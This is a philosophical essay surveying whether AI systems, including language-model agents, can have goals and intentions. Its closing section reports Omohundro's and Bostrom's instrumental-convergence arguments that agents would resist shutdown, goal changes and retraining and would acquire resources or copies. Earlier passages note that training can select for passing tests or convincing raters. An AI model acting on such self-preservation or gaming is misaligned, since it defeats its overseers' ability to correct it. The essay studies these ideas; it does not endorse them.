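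Berkich thinks it does not. He accepts that no roboticist could yet sensibly call her robot conscious, but he prefers Donald Davidson's account of intention. On that account, a person does one thing with the intention of doing another if she favours the second, believes the first will accomplish it, and acts because of these attitudes. The attitudes also have to cause the action in the right way. Suppose, for example, that Smith hopes to fly to London in England but boards a plane bound for London, Ontario, and a hijacker then diverts it to England. Smith's attitudes caused him to board, but he reaches England only by accident.

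Davidson's account requires an agent to believe that its own action will achieve the result, but it does not mention the word "I". Berkich argues that the agent need only have a belief about what is in fact itself, without thinking of it as "me". He adds that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger might be killed before he could climb. Baker later distinguished the robust first-person perspective of people from a rudimentary one found in infants and other animals. A dog that wants its bone and digs where it buried it reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. If that counts as agency, Baker's 1981 argument shows at most that machines are not reflective agents.

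Berkich also argues that Baker has too narrow an idea of programming. He compares programming, as Baker sees it, to cutting the notches in a plastic disc that determine a wind-up toy car's route. But some machines sense obstacles, learn by trial and error or write their own programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose the routes themselves. This is a good argument against the view that designers settle everything a machine does, but a weaker one against Baker, because a machine that gathers its own information may still have only third-person information.

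Berkich's case therefore depends mostly on Davidson's account, which removes the need for a thought containing "I" but still requires beliefs, and beliefs have to be about something. Berkich accepts that any intentions the rovers had would be of the crudest sort, and that someone would still need to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. Searle's question about where a machine's symbols get their meaning would also still need an answer.

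### Caring how things turn out

Searle thought that computers lacked certain causal powers, and Baker that they lacked a first-person perspective. Haugeland instead argued, in a 1979 essay summarised for students in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, that computers cannot understand ordinary language because they "don't give a damn". In one of his examples, a dog frightened a friend's pet rat, which ran up the leg of her jeans, and she had to lower them "very sheepishly" in front of passers-by to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest simplicity, stupidity or bashfulness. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating her embarrassment, and that this takes a sense of self that embarrassment can injure.

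This has failed as a prediction about translation. Current language models easily choose a suitable German word, and few people would conclude that they have known embarrassment. Haugeland's later argument does not depend on what machines can translate. He told Pagondiotis that for a thought to be about something, there must be a difference between getting that thing right and getting it wrong. An experiment can contradict a scientific theory, and a person who did not care about the contradiction could not be a scientist. Usually the scientist tries to make theory and observation agree. When this keeps failing, she may have to consider giving up the whole framework, which takes a deeper kind of responsibility.

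This caring differs from an organism's need to stay alive, since a scientist can care about a result that doesn't affect her survival. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies the idea to language models and treats caring and the capacity to take responsibility as necessary for any understanding at all. On that reading, a developer could not build a model that understands language first and add caring later.

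The invoicing agent does respond when its expectations are wrong, since it revises its work after a failed test. Haugeland would presumably say that it is only doing what its program makes it do. He held that people can choose whether to follow a rule, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program. But this compares a whole person with a piece of machinery. People and language models do refuse requests, even though neurons cannot refuse to fire and processors cannot refuse instructions. Haugeland calls the suggestion that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is also following a higher-priority rule "absurd, and even vile", but calling it that is a weak argument against it. It is harder to dismiss his basic thought that, if nothing matters to a system, it is unclear in what sense its wrong answers are mistakes for it. But using this thought against machines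 requires explaining what caring consists in, beyond behaving as the agent already does.

### The argument restated for language models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the older arguments to language models and concludes that they are not morally responsible for anything. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, and that such an agent needs original intentionality (which Keshet calls "intrinsic") and the ability to take its actions as its own. Together, these make up the kind of free will that responsibility requires, and language models have neither. Keshet compares the models to a thermometer, which malfunctions when its reading is wrong but does not make a mistake.

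Most of these premises are about agents in general. Only the claim that language models lack original intentionality and ownership of their actions is about machines. Keshet supports that claim partly with arguments that apply far beyond language models. One, Searle's, applies to any computer considered only as something that runs a program. Another comes from Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could have meaning for a system if only other symbols define them. His argument applies to any purely symbolic system but is weaker against a machine with sensors. Keshet replies that models which also process images or sound still rely mostly on text.

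The other supporting argument is specific to language models. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and then normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Keshet argues that a random pick is not a choice. That is true, but it gives the argument little support, because a developer can instead set the model to always take the most probable token, which removes the randomness but leaves the question of agency unresolved.

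Keshet also says that the model learns to predict text that people wrote, that this objective does not include truth, and that training involves no sampling. This describes the first stage of training but leaves out reward training, in which the model's own attempts are sampled and the model is shaped by whether they succeed. Keshet could reply that success by someone else's standard still means nothing to the model, but that reply needs a theory of where meaning comes from.

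Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, language models might still have goals. A dog digging up the lawn is trying to get a bone, even though it is not morally responsible for the digging.

### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett argues that if a machine's purposes are derived because it was made to serve someone, then human purposes are derived too. He begins with the coin detector in an American drinks machine. One of its internal states normally occurs when somebody inserts a quarter. A good fake also triggers that state, which counts as an error only because the owners want quarters. Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where for years such machines could not tell a quarter-balboa from an American quarter. Once its new owner adopts it for balboas, the same state means "balboa", and the American quarter becomes the fake. The meaning has changed although nothing inside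 the detector has. Most philosophers would accept this about a coin detector, but Dennett thinks it is also true of us.

In his main example, a person who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century arranges to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, since the sleeper can't give it instructions. There may be other such robots, so it also has to judge when to compete with them and when to form alliances. It will set itself subsidiary goals, which may lead to projects lasting a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon the sleeper for some other cause.

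If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then this robot never really plans or decides anything, because its purposes come from the sleeper. But Richard Dawkins had described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, an idea close to Lee's comparison of brains to representatives. We too can abandon the purpose we evolved to serve. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to protect the sleeper, then ours are derived because we exist to protect our genes. Dennett accepts that our purposes are derived and says we can still call them real.

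Dennett acknowledges the obvious difference that the sleeper has plans and genes have none. On Haugeland's definition, derived intentionality comes from something that already has intentionality, and genes have no more of it than stones do. Dennett answers that the source is natural selection, which favours some designs over others for good reasons without representing those reasons. An opponent can reply that selection has no mind, so human intentionality is original after all. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett expresses surprise that philosophers dismissed the idea of survival machines when the biology is uncontroversial. But they can accept the biology and still deny that benefiting from a design is the same as giving it meaning.

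Oddly, this reply implies that two identical robots could differ in whether they have purposes of their own. If engineers built one, and blind variation and selection produced the other over millions of generations, only the evolved robot could have its own purposes. The built one would have only its makers' purposes, even though the same internal causes led both robots to cross the same valley. Origins do matter for some things, such as whether a banknote is genuine, but it would be surprising if they alone settled whether a robot is trying to cross a valley.

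Dennett's example is a good reason to think that something made to serve someone else could still have its own purposes, but it does not show that his robot has them. Searle could reply that brains have the right causal powers and the robot's computer does not, whoever or whatever designed them.

The example also comes with a view of meaning that many philosophers reject. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as well as a fly, so the signal from its eye could mean "fly" or only "small dark moving thing". Dennett holds that once we have the best account of what the signal is for, no deeper fact could settle which it means, and he says the same about human thoughts. Saul Kripke, among others, finds it bizarre to suggest that a person does not know directly what she means by "plus".

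### Functions from selection and learning

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories that explain more exactly how a history could supply meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes them as holding that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating or helping the system respond to. For Millikan, functions come from selection. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why hearts exist now. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate food can occur when there is no food, which is how such theories explain error.

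Dretske put more weight on learning. He agreed with Searle about the computers of the time, and thought that any function an engineer assigns to a machine depends on the engineer's purposes. But in correspondence with Dennett he said that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it couldn't have it when it was first made. The sleeper's robot might acquire it in its first days or years, as it learned from its surroundings. Dennett objected that any line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken would be arbitrary. He also argued that if learning can give a state its meaning during one lifetime, evolution can do so over the history of a species, although Dretske denied that any beliefs or concepts are innate. Even if both objections are sound, neither is a reason to think that a machine can't acquire meaning by learning.

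Training looks like a process of this kind, because it keeps whatever lowers the penalty or raises the reward. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a version of this idea in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their view, a network's internal states can refer to things in the world if they carry information about those things and a history of selection has given them the function of carrying it. Direct contact with the world is not necessary, so a model that learns only from text could qualify.

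What training selects for matters a great deal. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that training a model to predict text selects for probable continuations, which often happen to be true. If a false continuation is the probable one, this training does nothing to discourage it. Later training, however, tends to select against false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. Coelho Mollo and Millière also give weight to training on human feedback, though they suggest more tentatively that prediction alone might be enough in narrow domains, such as sequences of game moves.

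They also conclude that some systems trained on both images and text are poor candidates, because nothing in their training gives their states functions that involve the world. Similarly, they think connecting a language model to a robot may not help if the robot's experience doesn't give the model such functions. This partly supports Searle's answer to the robot reply. A camera may add nothing if its images are only more input, but it might help if success or failure in the world changed how the system worked.

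A rater who cannot spot a false answer will reward a convincing one, so training on human feedback may select for answers that raters accept. Similarly, an agent rewarded for passing software tests may acquire the function of passing tests, and correct programs may matter only as far as the tests require them. On a function-based theory, therefore, a model's states could be about the world without the model having the goals its developers intended.

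Defenders of the derived view can object that a trained network's functions still belong to its developers, because they chose the reward. But "derived" seems to cover two different relations. The words in an encyclopedia depend on readers for their meaning now, and would lose it if everyone forgot the language. A sheepdog owes some of its abilities to the shepherds who bred its ancestors for a purpose, but its perception of a sheep is about a sheep whether or not anyone interprets it that way. If function-based theories are right, a trained network could resemble the sheepdog more than the encyclopedia, even though its developers chose what to reward.

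These theories face difficulties that don't depend on machines. In Davidson's "Swampman" example, an accident creates an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no history of selection or learning, so on the classical versions of these theories its states represent nothing, although it talks and behaves just as the person would. People who find this incredible may conclude that meaning depends on how a system is organised now. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also argues that the theories explain what a state represents only within a system already organised to use it. This means that a pattern in a language model's network that varies with some fact about the world represents that fact only if the rest of the network uses the pattern as a guide to it.

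Searle's defenders still need to say which causal powers of the brain produce meaning and why a trained computer cannot have them. Searle's comparison of computer programs to water pipes offers an intuition about which materials lack those powers, but it does not explain what the powers are. Baker's followers would have to show that forming an intention requires self-consciousness, even when a dog appears to form one without it.

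Those who think training can give a machine intentions need evidence that a particular model's internal states have functions involving the world, not only words or scores. They also need to show that the model has intentions as well as states that are about something. A model might have states about invoices yet never settle on a plan that guides what it does next.

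## The view that having goals is a matter of organisation and behaviour

Another tradition judges whether a system has goals by what it does and how it is organised, whereas the arguments against machine goals so far have depended mostly on where a machine's goals or meanings come from. On this view, if a system corrects itself when it strays from some state of affairs, and finds another route to it when the first one fails, then that state of affairs is its goal, regardless of whether the system is alive or who built it. People who hold this view therefore reject step 2 of the argument against machine intelligence.

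### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, engineers were building weapons that could follow a moving target. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used such machines to argue that "purpose" was a respectable scientific word. They proposed to study only how an object's output relates to its input, ignoring what the object is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. On their account, a clock runs in an orderly way but is not working towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so the purpose is not part of how it works. A target-seeking torpedo has its purpose built in, because the size of its error at each moment controls what it does next, a process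 engineers call negative feedback.

The same analysis seemed to fit people. Someone who reaches for a glass of water chooses the goal, and the muscles follow. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. A target-seeking machine that overcorrects fails in the same way. Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the comparison in 1950, in a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and controls steered the car instead of a driver.

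In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. He argued that a torpedo serves the purpose of the crew that fired it. Like a hunting animal, it can sense and move, and feedback connects the two. But the animal also needs the food, and without that need the chase would have no point for it. The torpedo has no stake in the outcome, since it loses nothing by missing and is destroyed if it hits.

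Jonas is right that feedback does not make anything matter to the torpedo. But this refutes Rosenblueth and colleagues only if a goal has to matter to the system that has it, which is the point in dispute. An engineer can tell that the torpedo is organised to reach the ship without settling whether the torpedo cares. Its goal is assigned, and Jonas's argument is a good reason to deny that it is also intrinsic.

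The feedback account also has trouble with goals that do not exist yet. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point. A ship makes noise that a torpedo can follow. The invoicing agent's goal, however, is a program that gives correct totals, and no such program exists to send signals until the agent has finished. A comparison between the totals it gets and the totals it should get corrects the agent, so something in or around the agent has to represent the correct totals. Many human goals are like this, and an account of them seems to need something like beliefs and desires.

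### The intentional stance

Dennett treated beliefs and desires as tools for prediction. One way to predict what a thing will do is to apply the laws of physics to its parts, which he called the physical stance. Another is to assume that it will work as its design requires, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. This is the design stance. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, and Dennett described how to use it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987):

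1. Decide to treat the thing as rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

The physical stance is useless for predicting what the invoicing agent will do, because nobody can trace the currents through all those chips. The design stance helps a little, but nobody can predict which file the agent will open just from knowing that a network assigns probabilities to tokens. The prediction is easy from the intentional stance. The agent has read the complaint, so it ought to believe that some totals are wrong by a penny. It ought to want them right, so it will probably look for the code that does the rounding.

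Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition. This may attribute goals to too many things. A thermostat could count as wanting the room to be at twenty degrees, believing it is colder, and turning on the heating for that reason.

The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted something close to this view. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that even a thermostat can have beliefs, and he later suggested that it might have exactly three: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He did not think this made it much like a person. He ascribed mental qualities separately, so a machine could have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs or a sense of humour. He also distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions. An ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information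 about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is straightforward, but we hardly need to. McCarthy included thermostats because the theory works better with the simple cases left in, which is roughly why mathematicians include zero and one among the numbers.

He thought people had good reasons to describe more complicated programs in terms of beliefs and goals, even when they had the complete code. People usually cannot observe a program's state at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. A programmer may also find a fault sooner by asking which false belief the program has than by reading every line.

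Defenders of the intentional stance can therefore reply that some systems are easier to predict as agents than as mechanisms, and that a thermostat is not one of them. If someone leaves a hot cup of tea beside its sensor in a freezing room, the heating goes off, as anyone who knows about the sensor would expect. Only someone who already understood the mechanism would think to say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is warm. Dennett imagined improving the device so that it could check the room's temperature in several ways and order its own fuel. It would then be harder to fool and would have more ways to keep the room warm. Each improvement would make a description of its parts longer, while "it is trying to keep the room warm" would stay the same length and would let us predict more of what the device does.

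On this view, having goals is a matter of degree. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, accepts this and gives two conditions for agency: that it is useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals, and that the system adapts robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward regards the conditions as essentially equivalent, but a system can meet the first without the second. For example, it is useful to treat a chess program as wanting to win, even though it can't adapt to anything except chess. Language models have almost the opposite problem, since they work in many settings but irrelevant features of a prompt may change their behaviour.

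### What intentions do

A system could have goals in this sense without having intentions. The improved thermostat may respond to whatever is happening now and never settle on a course of action. Bratman argued that people need intentions partly because they have limited time to think. If the traveller bound for Lisbon reconsidered her trip every hour, she would have little time left to arrange it, and nobody could make plans that depended on hers. Because she has settled on going, she also has further problems to solve, rules out conflicting options, and looks for another flight if hers is cancelled.

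The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put this into formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), starting from what they called a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it believes *p* is not yet true, has the goal that *p* will become true, and will not give up this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. An intention to do something is, roughly, a persistent goal of having done it knowingly and not by accident.

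Cohen and Levesque illustrated how hard it is to get commitment right with a story about a household robot. Its owner asks for a beer, and the robot agrees but never brings one, because it has decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and the next time it brings the beer even though the owner has said "never mind". After another repair, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. The robot fetches it, smashes the bottle on the way back and rolls off, explaining that it may drop a commitment that has become impossible. Cohen and Levesque could deal with "never mind" by making a goal depend on a reason, so that the robot stops once it believes its owner no longer wants the beer. But a rule about when to give up is not enough to prevent the smashed bottle, because a robot that had the goal of delivering the beer would not have chosen to make delivery impossible.

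Programmers built similar ideas into belief-desire-intention systems. Such a program keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it is meant to achieve, and which plans it has adopted. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, looks for plans that would serve its goals now, adopts one, and carries out the next step. Its intentions are stored as entries in a list, so they can be inspected, and deleting one changes what the program does. Searle would say that the entries have meaning only for the programmers. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that these frameworks usually take intention as a basic notion instead of explaining it, and that they do not combine easily with systems that learn from data.

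A language model has no such list unless someone adds one, but something else may serve the same purpose. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing records to a new database, a job that takes most of a day. Early on, the agent writes that it will copy the customer records, then the invoices, and switch to the new database only when the new records match the old ones.

This plan can give the agent further problems to solve. To copy the invoices, it has to find out how the old columns correspond to the new ones, so it looks for documentation. The plan can also rule out some actions. The agent may see that deleting duplicate customers from the old database would save time, but leave them alone because it will need them for the comparison. And if a large transfer fails, it may try smaller batches. An observer who saw all this would have as much reason to attribute an intention to the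 agent as to a human engineer doing the same job. If the agent instead deleted the duplicates and then announced that it was ready to compare the records, the plan would not be constraining it in the way Bratman's account requires.

Stability is harder to judge. Between calls to the model, the commitment may exist only as text in the model's input. When the input gets too long, the surrounding program may replace it with a summary. If the summary omits the words "only when the two sets of records match", the agent may switch databases too early without having reconsidered. A stray comment in a file could also divert it from its plan. People forget their intentions too, so losing one does not show that the agent never had it, though a person does not usually lose an intention because someone else shortened her notes.

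The written plan may also have no effect. The network might have produced the same actions without it, in which case the text would only describe them. An experimenter could test this by changing the plan halfway through, for example by swapping two remaining steps, and seeing whether the agent follows the new version. If its later actions change systematically with such edits, the text does much of what an entry in a belief-desire-intention program does. If they do not, any intention must be somewhere in the network.

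### A causal definition of intention

Cohen and Levesque also wanted to allow an agent to expect a side effect without intending it. The billing agent may know that copying the records will slow the company's website, but slowing the website is not part of its plan. Ward and colleagues try to capture this difference without looking for a stored plan. On their first definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action certain to bring about the same outcome.

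In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, for illustration, that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4 to him, and he does not care about the car.

| What Bob does | What happens regardless of his choice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the fire | Nothing | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Leaves the garage alone | Nothing | 0 |
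| Leaves the garage alone | He gets the payout | 10 |
| Leaves the garage alone | Alice's car burns | 0 |

If Bob were going to get the payout anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, since 10 is more than 6. So he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still prefer to start the fire, since 6 is more than 0. He foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it. A court might still treat the loss as intended, because some legal notions of intent include side effects that are almost certain.

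The full definition compares the policy an agent follows, π, with an alternative policy, π̂. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes. *U* is the agent's utility, a number for how good things are by its own standards, and *E* stands for the expected or average value. In a slightly simplified notation, the agent intends a set of outcomes *Y* if there is some alternative π̂ for which

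*E*[*U* | π] ≤ *E*[*U* | π̂, with *Y* as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. For Bob, the left side is 6. The right side is 10 when *Y* is the payout and 0 when it is the burned car. When *Y* contains both the payout and the car, the right side is again 10, but the payout alone was enough, so the car does not count as intended.

The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and also ends up on a mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 6 minus 3, or 3. If she kept the money and got one of the benefits anyway, she would have only 2, which is worse than donating, but any two benefits would give her 4, which is better. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so each is intended.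 Being on the mailing list is not intended, because it doesn't change any of these values.

What an agent intends depends on what it believes. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to cause it that way, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

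Nobody can directly observe what a machine believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. An experimenter makes sure that an outcome will occur whatever the system does. If the system then changes its behaviour, it had intended that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that chooses optimally however the experimenter changes its surroundings, and that departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so. Someone could use this method to find out what the invoicing agent was trying to do, by making the tests pass whatever the code says and letting the agent see this. If it stopped work and left the totals wrong, passing the tests was probably its aim. If it went on to correct the rounding, passing the tests was at least not its whole reason for acting.

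This test can mislead because telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed may also affect its behaviour in other ways. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it did so, but it refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence named the explosive in English, and it seems more likely that this made the danger more obvious than that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach him, as the test implies.

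Another difficulty is that a thermostat seems to pass the test. If someone keeps the room at twenty degrees by other means, the thermostat stops heating, so it had apparently intended to warm the room. Its switching rule stays the same and only its output changes, but a language model's network also stays the same when an experimenter changes the prompt, so this does not distinguish the two. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition applies to a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the model of a rational agent. The definition is therefore a good way to find out what a system intends, if it has intentions, but a poor way to establish that it has them. It also leaves out intentions for the future, which were Bratman's main subject.

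### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a measure of how far a system pursues a goal at all. Their measure is how much better one can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. An observer who thinks that the mouse wants the cheese should not assume that it never makes mistakes. The observer therefore considers a whole range of imaginary mice, from hopeless to perfect, which choose action *a* with probability

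*p*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′))

where the sum covers all the available actions. The number β represents how reliably the mouse chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes for the cheese. The score for goal-directedness is then

max over β of *E*[log *p*(*a*) − log(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of available actions and the average is over what the real mouse does. For a longer task, the scores for the separate decisions add up.

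Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing, the average is log ½, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident.

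A high score is evidence that an agent did not reach its goal by accident, and the evidence is stronger when the goal is harder to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a grid in which an agent had to reach a goal square without going over a cliff. When they added more goal squares, even a perfect agent's score fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

The score also depends on which outcomes someone thinks to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. The goal has to be something beyond the system's output, such as the state of the billing records.

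Even with a sensible choice of outcome, the measure does not distinguish thermostats from mice. A thermostat that always switches the heating correctly scores 0.69 for each reading, the same as the perfect mouse, and after a thousand readings its total is far higher than that of a mouse that has turned once. This happens because the measure compares the agent hypothesis with random choice. Dennett's defenders needed a comparison with the best mechanical explanation, which for a thermostat is excellent. MacDermott and colleagues mention earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others that comes closer to this by estimating the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

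Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every strategy is equally good there, so the mouse's search looks no different from aimless wandering. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot influence, and they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which does not rule one out. That is a reasonable answer, but the mouse may still be searching, and someone would have to watch it in a grid with cheese to find out.

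Rajcic and Søgaard also ask exactly what the mouse's goal is. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The mouse might want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat it later. With two mice, one that moves away from the cheese may have lost the scent or be bluffing, and working out what each expects of the other soon becomes too complex to compute. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

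They are right that behaviour leaves some of these questions open. An experimenter can settle a few, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. The same is true of people. There may be no fact about whether a woman who goes to the kitchen for coffee wants that particular cup or just some coffee, but she clearly differs from someone who has wandered in by mistake. Uncertainty about how to describe a goal precisely is a weak reason to think that having one depends on the observer.

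### Whether usefulness is evidence of agency

The philosopher Christian List also wants to avoid making agency depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) keeps Dennett's test but treats passing it as evidence of agency, not as its definition. If people can best explain a system by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, just as physicists have evidence that gravity exists if assuming it best explains what they observe.

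For List, an agent acts towards goals on the basis of states that represent how things are and how they are to be. An AI system could have such states even if its training rewarded only good predictions, because an accurate map of the world is useful for making predictions. A system that runs an algorithm can still be an agent, just as a voter whose brain runs on electrochemical signals still has reasons for choosing a party. It also matters little that many systems act only when prompted. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

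List does not want to count thermostats or chess computers as agents. Describing a chess computer as a device that turns each position into a particular next position explains its play about as well as saying that it wants to win. He thinks people should regard a system as an agent only when doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. In his view, this is often true of human beings, and it would be equally true of an AI system too complex for any other explanation to be practical. He applies the argument to free will, which on his account also requires alternative possibilities and control over one's actions, but his argument about agency does not depend on those further requirements. Jonas could accept the argument about agency and still deny that the outcome matters to the machine, because List's evidence concerns what guides a system's behaviour, not what is good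 or bad for it.

The comparison with gravity is questionable, because gravity would not disappear if physicists had faster computers. If a chess program counts as an agent only when nobody can explain it in another way, it could stop counting as one as soon as someone built a better tool for reading programs. McCarthy acknowledged that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs had to do with the limits of human knowledge, so they may have more to do with the people making the predictions than with the programs.

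Dennett answered this by imagining Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered shares, but they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. List makes a similar point about causes. A committee member's intention to vote "yes" explains why her arm goes up, because without the intention it would have stayed down, and with it her arm would have gone up even if her neurons had been in a slightly different state. Similarly, changing the billing agent's goal would change what it does, but moving it to another computer would not. These are facts about the system, and they would remain true however well anyone understood the chips.

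A harder objection to answer is specific to language models. The best way to predict what an actor playing Hamlet will do on stage is to assume that he wants to avenge his father, although the actor has no such desire. The prediction works because Shakespeare wrote the part of someone who does. Since language models learned from text about people with goals, they would probably behave like agents whether they have goals or are only continuing a familiar pattern. If both explanations predict the same behaviour, the behaviour is not evidence for one over the other. List's argument is therefore weaker for a language model than for a dog, which did not learn its behaviour from text about agents.

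The two explanations predict different behaviour in situations that the training text does not cover. A model that was only continuing a pattern should lose track of its supposed goal in such a situation, just as an actor playing a man who wants revenge on his uncle stops pursuing it if the theatre catches fire. If the actor kept hunting for the uncle after the play had closed, and made a new plan whenever the last one failed, he would no longer be acting. The comparison with an actor is therefore less convincing for an agent that keeps finding new ways to make two sets of billing records match, in a database that nobody has written about, and stops when they do.

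## The view that almost any goal gives a reason for self-preservation

An agent trying to make two sets of billing records match will fail if somebody shuts it down halfway through. It therefore seems to have a reason to stay on, even if it does not care about its own existence. Jonas and Jaeger thought that organisms have goals because they need to survive. In this argument, the goal comes first, perhaps from a developer or a user, and survival matters only as a means to it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If the argument is right, a machine with no needs could still have something to lose, which casts doubt on step 3 of the case against machine intelligence.

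### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies they will have unless someone counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. As he explains in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the robot plays no chess once it is off, so it should try to stay on. It should also resist a change of goal that would make it play less, and try to get more computing power, better algorithms or extra copies of itself if these would help. He thinks the same reasoning applies to committees, companies and insect hives. He allows exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

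Omohundro assumed that advanced systems would come to act like the rational agents of economic theory, who choose the action with the highest expected utility. He reasoned that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles without becoming better off. A system that could improve itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. The argument for self-protection is weaker for a system that still has them, such as a language model whose behaviour changes with irrelevant details of the prompt.

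The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, including self-preservation, because these would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. Bostrom concluded that even agents that don't value their own survival for its own sake would often care about it to some degree as a means. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas people file tax returns without any urge to do so, to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

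Bostrom also thought that a software agent could have more reason to preserve its final goals than to preserve itself. An agent that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as another with the same goal keeps running. But if someone retrained every copy to pursue a different goal, there might be no agent left to pursue the original one.

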